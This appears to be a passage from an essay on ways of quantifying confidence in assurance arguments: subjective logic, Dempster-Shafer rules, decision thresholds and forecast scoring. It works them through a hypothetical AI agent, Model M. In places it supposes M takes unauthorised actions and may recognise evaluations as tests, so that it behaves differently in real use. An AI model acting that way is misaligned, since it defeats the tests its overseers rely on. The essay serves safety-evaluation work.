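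If the claim needs both supports, $p$ and $q$ become weights for how much a missing support should reduce confidence. With $v=(p+q)/2$, the formula is

$$g(A)=v\,\bigl[g(B)g(C)+(1-q)\,g(B)(1-g(C))+(1-p)(1-g(B))\,g(C)\bigr]$$

If both weights are 1, the result is the product, 0.56. With weights of 0.9 and 0.7, it is 0.52. When Guiochet and colleagues tried the method on a walking-assistance robot, the argument had 65 nodes, and only two of its steps used alternative supports. If other safety cases are similar, the calculation for sub-claims that are all needed will mostly determine confidence in the main claim.

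The model assumes that no element of the argument can turn out to be false, so disbelief is always zero. That would exclude Test C, which provides only evidence against S.

### A subjective-logic operator for every step

Herd and colleagues' 2026 proposal for assurance arguments keeps a measure of disbelief. It assigns a subjective opinion to every claim and piece of evidence, and an operator to every step. The operator is conjunction when the claim needs every sub-claim, disjunction when any one sub-claim is enough, and fusion when several sources give evidence about the same claim.

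Each step also has an explicit *warrant*, the pair of opinions that conditional deduction requires. A critic who doubts an inference can dispute its warrant without disputing the evidence.

In the worked case, a system is safe if it deals with two hazards. One piece of evidence supports the claim about hazard 1, and a second line of support for that claim has no evidence yet. Either of two safeguards would be enough for hazard 2. Under every warrant, the opinion about the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true, and the conclusion is certainly false if the premise is false.

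| Step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on hazard 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Evidence on the first safeguard | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence on the second safeguard | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First safeguard works | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Second safeguard works | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Hazard 1 is under control | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Hazard 2 is under control (either safeguard) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
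| The system is safe (both hazards) | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The belief that the first safeguard works is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The missing evidence on hazard 1 does not lower the belief in the main claim, because fusing an opinion with a completely uncertain one leaves the first unchanged. In a conjunction, the same gap would have greatly reduced that belief.

It also matters that the two safeguards are alternatives and not two sources about one claim. Disjunction gives a belief of about 0.90 and a disbelief of 0.05 that at least one of them works. Cumulative fusion would give 0.71 and 0.22, because it would count the evidence against the second safeguard as evidence against both. (One of the paper's tables swaps the labels for these two steps, though the calculation uses the right operators.)

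Warrants set an upper limit on belief in the main claim, as link probabilities do for a single test. Even if all three pieces of evidence were certain, the belief that the system is safe would be only 0.86, because each level of the argument adds some doubt.

The final belief of 0.74 is higher than a strict reading of "belief" would allow, because multiplying the beliefs for the two hazards and the last warrant gives 0.82 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.66. Subjective logic's conjunction turns some of the uncertainty into belief so that the expected probabilities multiply correctly. The result therefore depends partly on base rates, and 0.74 is not the share of cases in which the evidence establishes safety.

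The warrants would also need to change for M. Under the example's warrants, a high violation rate on Test A's tempting tasks would prove S false, when it should only count against S. Each step needs its own pair of opinions, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to supply many of them in a large argument. They also note that conjunction and disjunction, like cumulative fusion, assume independent evidence.

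### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

The most extensive criticism of such methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used weighted averages. The proposers usually supported their method with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway list an empirical assessment for only two of the twelve.

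Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases in which each method gives an implausible answer. Where possible, they kept the structure and rules of the proposers' own example, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. One counterexample doesn't prove that a method is worse than the alternatives, but it shows that the method's output can't always be trusted. They conclude that these methods need more validation, such as controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

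Guiochet and colleagues' method is one of the three for which they list no counterexample, but its formula for sub-claims that are all needed produces one. Suppose a system has a single serious hazard, and the developer is certain that it is under control. With full confidence in the inference, confidence in the system's safety is 1. Now the developer adds a minor hazard with a weight of 0.1 and is equally certain that this one is under control. With $g(B)=g(C)=1$, the formula reduces to

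$$g(A)=v=\frac{1+0.1}{2}=0.55$$

Confidence falls from 100% to 55% because the developer dealt with an extra, unimportant hazard. This happens because $p$ and $q$ represent the importance of each sub-claim, but their average also represents confidence in the inference, so an unimportant sub-claim makes the whole inference look doubtful.

### How defenders reply

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 uses numbers only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. Other methods rely on the calculation to detect a bad argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby think it can't do well. They also say their new method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

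This method has its own problems. In one of their examples, a developer is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident of the same thing from static analysis, which examines code without running it. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%. The developer is also 90% confident in the side assumption that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. The method multiplies 99.5% by this 90% and gets 89.6%.

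Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side assumption is low. But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the extra evidence has made things worse. The error comes from treating the claim as unsupported if the side assumption fails, when the developer would still have the test results. Averaging over the two cases gives a more sensible answer:

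$$0.9\times0.995+0.1\times0.95\approx0.99$$

A more modest defence is that the numbers are useful for comparison, even if their absolute values mean little. A developer could use them to find the weakest part of an argument or to choose between two versions of it. This is reasonable, but a faulty formula can also produce wrong comparisons. In the last example, a developer who followed the formula would leave out the static analysis.

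Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that avoiding numbers has risks. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of the opposite mistake is the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low while engineers had serious concerns about the seals. Both examples support giving the reasons for a number along with the number, but neither shows that a particular formula works.

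### What practitioners and developers do

People who work with safety cases mostly distrust these methods. Barrett and colleagues cite structured interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no opinion or an unclear one, and one was positive. At most two mentioned each of Dempster-Shafer theory, Bayesian networks and Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. Some doubted that anyone can reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number, and some doubted that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

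Nineteen people are a small sample, and unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. Herd and colleagues cite a recent study in which the main concerns were the extra effort and the lack of guidance on building quantitative models and interpreting their results. Better tools and instructions could help with both, but they would not answer the objection that the results are untrustworthy.

In aviation and the car industry, standards specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI and knew of no standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence. Each developer therefore has to decide how to combine its evaluations and how much evidence is enough. People who build a safety case for their own product are likely to favour evidence that supports it, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders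 search the argument for defeaters. An outside reviewer could, for instance, notice that a developer had counted a clean malware test as support for S.

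## Deciding and reporting

The developer can make two mistakes about Model M, releasing it when U is true or delaying it when S is true. Let $L$ be the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an unneeded delay costs one unit, releasing M has an expected cost of $L\,P(U)$ and delaying it has an expected cost of $1-P(U)$. Releasing is no more costly than delaying when

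$$P(U)\le\frac{1}{1+L}$$

With $L=4$, the limit is 0.20. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds. From even odds, the results would have to multiply the odds of S by 4, but M's three results multiply them by only 1.5. If only one in ten comparable agents satisfied S, the required factor would be 36.

Choosing $L$ is a value judgement. The developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while customers may bear much of the harm from an unsafe release, so a developer who chooses $L$ after seeing the results could pick a value that permits release. Kaur recommends registering decision criteria in advance.

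Dempster's rule, with independent tests, gave U a belief of 0.318 and a plausibility of 0.455. If we read these as limits on the probability of U, the whole interval is above 0.20 and the developer should delay. The same is true for any $L$ above about 2.1. But the interval doesn't include a prior. A developer who could defend a prior probability of at least 0.73 for S would get a probability of U below 0.20 from the same results, and could release M.

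### When the interval straddles the limit

Yager's rule gave U an interval of 0.14 to 0.76. The developer should release M if the lower figure is right and delay if the upper figure is, so the developer needs a further rule to decide.

Smets split the ignorance evenly and called the result the *pignistic probability*, from the Latin for a bet. U gets 0.14 + 0.31 = 0.45, so the developer should delay. In his two-level model, described in *A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System* (2013), people hold their beliefs as mass functions and convert them to probabilities only when they have to decide. If another test result comes in later, they combine it with the original masses, so the even split never counts as evidence.

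Smets had two main arguments for this. First, people whose bets don't follow a single probability distribution can accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Second, the even split is the only conversion that is *linear*, so a mixture of two mass functions converts to the same mixture of their probabilities. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reports that few people found linearity compelling as an axiom. Smets later derived it from expected utility, but Denœux thinks that argument needs to be re-examined.

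The main objection is that the result depends on how finely we divide the answers. Denœux gives an example in which an investor averages the payoffs under three economic scenarios. If the investor splits the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, the best investment changes. The decision about M can change in the same way. On Test A alone, the pignistic probability of U is 0.20, which just permits release. If the developer divides U into "somewhat too often" and "far too often", the ignorance is split three ways and the probability of U rises to 0.27, which is too high for release. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013), which defends the conversion, also treats the choice of division as important. The objection matters less with Yager's masses for all three tests, because the developer would have to divide S into ten parts to bring U below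 0.20.

Lohn's conversion sets the ignorance aside. It gives U a probability of 0.37 under both Dempster's rule and Yager's, because the two rules differ only in how they treat the conflict. The developer should therefore delay under either rule.

A more cautious developer can act on the worst case by comparing the plausibility of U, 0.76, with the limit. This avoids inventing a probability where there is no evidence, and it protects people who would be harmed by an undetected fault. The rule can still permit release. It would have done so for M before Test C, when Tests A and B, assuming independence, gave U a plausibility of exactly 0.20.

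The objection is much stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic. With $L=100$, the plausibility of U must be below 1%, so the belief in S must be above 99%. If all the tests share a link, the probability of that link must also be above 99%. By the earlier formula for past cases, the developer would need about 98 similar cases in which the link held and none in which it failed. No developer is likely to have such a record for a new kind of agent, so in practice the rule would forbid release for years. Some regulators might want that. But even a correct delay does harm if it leaves customers using an older and less safe agent, and the calculation should include that harm.

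The third response is to gather more evidence. Under the *maximality* rule, which Denœux takes from work on imprecise probability, a developer prefers one action to another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set. For Yager's interval, the rule gives no preference between release and delay, so the evidence doesn't settle the decision.

Other rules can hide this. The *Hurwicz criterion* scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst expected costs. Releasing M costs between 0.56 and 3.04 units, and delaying it costs between 0.24 and 0.86, so delay wins whatever the weights. Yet if the probability of U is 0.14, release is better, because it costs 0.56 and delay costs 0.86. The scores don't show this because they combine costs from different probabilities: delay's best case occurs when U is likely, and release's when S is likely.

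Gathering evidence has a drawback because it keeps M off the market. In the Bayesian calculation from even odds, S has a probability of 0.60, so delaying M has an expected loss of 0.60 units. Even a perfect test couldn't reduce the expected loss by more than that. If the combined loss from testing and waiting would be greater, the developer should decide now.

### Which assumptions change the decision

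To find out how fragile the decision is, the developer can choose a plausible range for each input, ideally before seeing how it affects the result, and recalculate the interval for U. The table shows the results of raising and lowering each link probability by 0.2, then changing the dependence assumption and the combination rule. "Unsettled" means that the interval straddles 0.20.

| Change | Interval for U | Decision |
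|---|---|---|
| None (Dempster's rule, independent tests) | 0.32 to 0.45 | Delay |
| Test A's link at 0.4 | 0.41 to 0.59 | Delay |
| Test A's link at 0.8 | 0.19 to 0.28 | Unsettled |
| Test B's link at 0.34 | 0.39 to 0.56 | Delay |
| Test B's link at 0.74 | 0.23 to 0.33 | Delay |
| Test C's link at 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.33 | Unsettled |
| Test C's link at 0.9 | 0.64 to 0.71 | Delay |
| A and B share a link with probability 0.7 | 0.43 to 0.62 | Delay |
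| Cautious rule for A and B | 0.48 to 0.69 | Delay |
| Yager's rule, independent tests | 0.14 to 0.76 | Unsettled |

No single change permits release. Release would require Test A's link probability to rise from 0.6 to about 0.87, Test B's to rise from 0.54 to about 0.90, or Test C's to fall to zero.

However, changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. If all three link probabilities take their most favourable values in the table, the interval falls to between 0.06 and 0.12, and the developer can release M. This result depends on A and B being independent. If they share a link with a probability of 0.7, each is sound with a probability of at most 0.7, and the belief in U stays above 0.20 even with Test C's link at 0.5.

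The two combination rules also lead to different decisions only if the shared link is left out. Including it changes Yager's interval to 0.23 to 0.80, entirely above the limit, so both rules lead to delay. The developer would therefore gain more from finding out whether A and B share a link than from arguing about which rule to use.

### Choosing the next test

The same calculation can show which work is worth doing next. The table starts from the version with a shared link and Dempster's rule, assuming each piece of work goes well.

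| Next piece of work | Interval for U | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 to 0.62 | Delay |
| 500 more clean tasks in Test A | 0.43 to 0.62 | Delay |
| A new clean test, as strong as A, that relies on the shared link | 0.42 to 0.59 | Delay |
| Compare M in simulation and real use, raising the shared link to 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.25 | Unsettled |
| Search usage logs, lowering Test C's link to 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.38 | Unsettled |
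| Both the comparison and the log search | 0.02 to 0.11 | Release |

Adding more test items would achieve almost nothing. The two checks on links can change the decision only together. The log search should probably come first because it might take only a few days. If it shows that the conditions in Test C are common, the developer can stop there and fix M.

The comparison may not go well, since Test C has already lowered the probability of the shared link from 0.70 to 0.43. If the comparison shows that M behaves differently in real use, Tests A and B lose their value as evidence, and U's interval becomes 0.70 to 1. That result would still be useful, because the developer would know not to run more tests of the same kind.

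Barrett and colleagues propose a score for ranking such work. For each doubt about a safety case, they calculate how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the developer refuted the doubt. They add the probability that the doubt is justified, then divide the sum by the effort needed to investigate the doubt. In their cyber-misuse example, refuting a doubt about slow detection of attacks would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting a doubt about whether managers would shut the system down would raise it only to 0.20. With their invented figures for probability and effort, the first doubt scores 1.38 and the second 0.85.

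With equal weights, the score hardly depends on the gain in confidence. The first doubt would score 1.25 even if refuting it added no confidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend trying different weights and acknowledge that the method assumes the doubts are independent. The method would also miss pairs of tests like the comparison and the log search for M, where neither is enough alone. With only a few candidate tests, recalculating the decision for each combination is safer than relying on a score.

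### A report that readers can recalculate

The developer should report the inputs as well as the conclusion, so that a reader who disagrees with one of the developer's judgements can replace it and get a new answer. Kaur's template covers the individual results, and the table below adds what a reader needs to combine them. The right-hand column is a draft for Model M.

| Item | Entry for Model M |
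|---|---|
| Target claim (S) | In the six months after release, M takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of paying customers' tasks. Covers the release version with its system prompt, permissions and monitoring |
| All tests run, including unfavourable ones | A: no violations in 500 tasks. B: no successes in 5 campaigns (40% success against the control). C: one reproduced violation in one project |
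| Link probabilities and their basis | A 0.6, B 0.54, C 0.7. All are judgements, with no record of similar cases |
| Masses after discounting | A: 0.60 on S. B: 0.50 on S. C: 0.70 on U. The rest is ignorance |
| Dependence | A and B share a link with probability 0.7, because M may recognise both as tests and both may omit the same risky tasks |
| Combination rule and conflict | Dempster's rule. Conflict of 0.47 |
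| Result for U | 0.43 to 0.62 |
| Results under other assumptions | Independent tests: 0.32 to 0.45. Yager's rule: 0.23 to 0.80 with the shared link, 0.14 to 0.76 without it |
| Prior | None in the interval. Release would need a prior for S of at least 0.81, or 0.73 if the tests are independent |
| Cost ratio and limit | $L=4$, so the probability of U must be at most 0.20 |
| Decision | Delay |
| What could change it | Evidence that M behaves the same in simulation and real use, together with evidence that the conditions in Test C are rare |
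| Forecast for later scoring | Probability of S: 0.48, from even prior odds |

The row for link probabilities needs the most supporting text, because a reader can check the arithmetic in minutes but can't judge the 0.6 for Test A without the four estimates behind it (construct, inputs, carry-over and scoring) and the reasons for each. If the developer chose $L$, the report should also explain why an unsafe release is only four times as bad as an unneeded delay.

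### Scoring the beliefs later

The last row of the report lets someone check the forecast after six months. The usual way to score a probability is with a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.48 scores 0.27 if S is true and 0.23 if it is false.

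Scoring beliefs as if they were probabilities is a problem because beliefs can break the laws of probability. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, proves that under certain conditions, any set of numbers that breaks these laws scores worse than some genuine probability, whichever outcome occurs. For example, Dempster's rule with independent tests gave S a belief of 0.545 and U a belief of 0.318. Their squared errors add up to 0.308 if S is true and 0.762 if U is true. For the pignistic probabilities, 0.614 and 0.386, the totals are 0.299 and 0.753, both lower.

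The beliefs measure support and don't forecast the truth, so this doesn't show that they were wrong. *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021) uses a penalty suited to belief functions, which allows for the possibility that we may only ever learn that the answer lies in some set. That could happen with M if reviewers check too few tasks to tell whether its violation rate was above 1 in 1,000.

Intervals are also hard to score. Earlier researchers had proved that fixed scoring formulas can't in general guarantee that a forecaster does best by reporting an honest interval. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) trace the problem to the forecaster's indecision, because each probability in the interval gives a different expected score. They propose that decision-makers say how they might turn an interval into a decision, for example by averaging or by taking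 the worst case. To prevent manipulation, the decision-makers announce only the probability of using each method, and the score depends on which method is chosen at random. For M, a regulator would have to announce those probabilities before the developer wrote its report.

Even with a good scoring rule, telling two methods apart takes many cases. Suppose one method gives S a probability of 0.60 for every model, another gives 0.48, and 60% of the claims turn out to be true. The first method's Brier score is better by only 0.0144 on average. That gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 270 independent claims. A developer that releases a few models a year would need decades to collect that many, and its methods and models would have changed long before then.

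Rare failures make the problem worse, because a failure that happens on average once in 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing in any given 10,000. A lack of reported incidents doesn't prove that S was true, because customers may not notice or report an unauthorised action, so someone has to check a random sample of tasks. Lohn hopes there will always be too few catastrophes to show whether belief and plausibility are more accurate than probability.

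Delays also remove cases from the record. If the developer holds M back and retrains it, nobody will learn whether S was true of the original version. The record will then consist mostly of models that looked safe, so it can't show how often the method delayed a safe model.

Forecasts about the next check on a link can be scored much sooner. Before the log search, the developer could write down the probability that the conditions in Test C occur in at least 1 in 1,000 tasks, and learn the answer within days. A developer that makes dozens of such forecasts a year would soon find out whether it tends to be overconfident about links, though they wouldn't directly test its combined beliefs about S.
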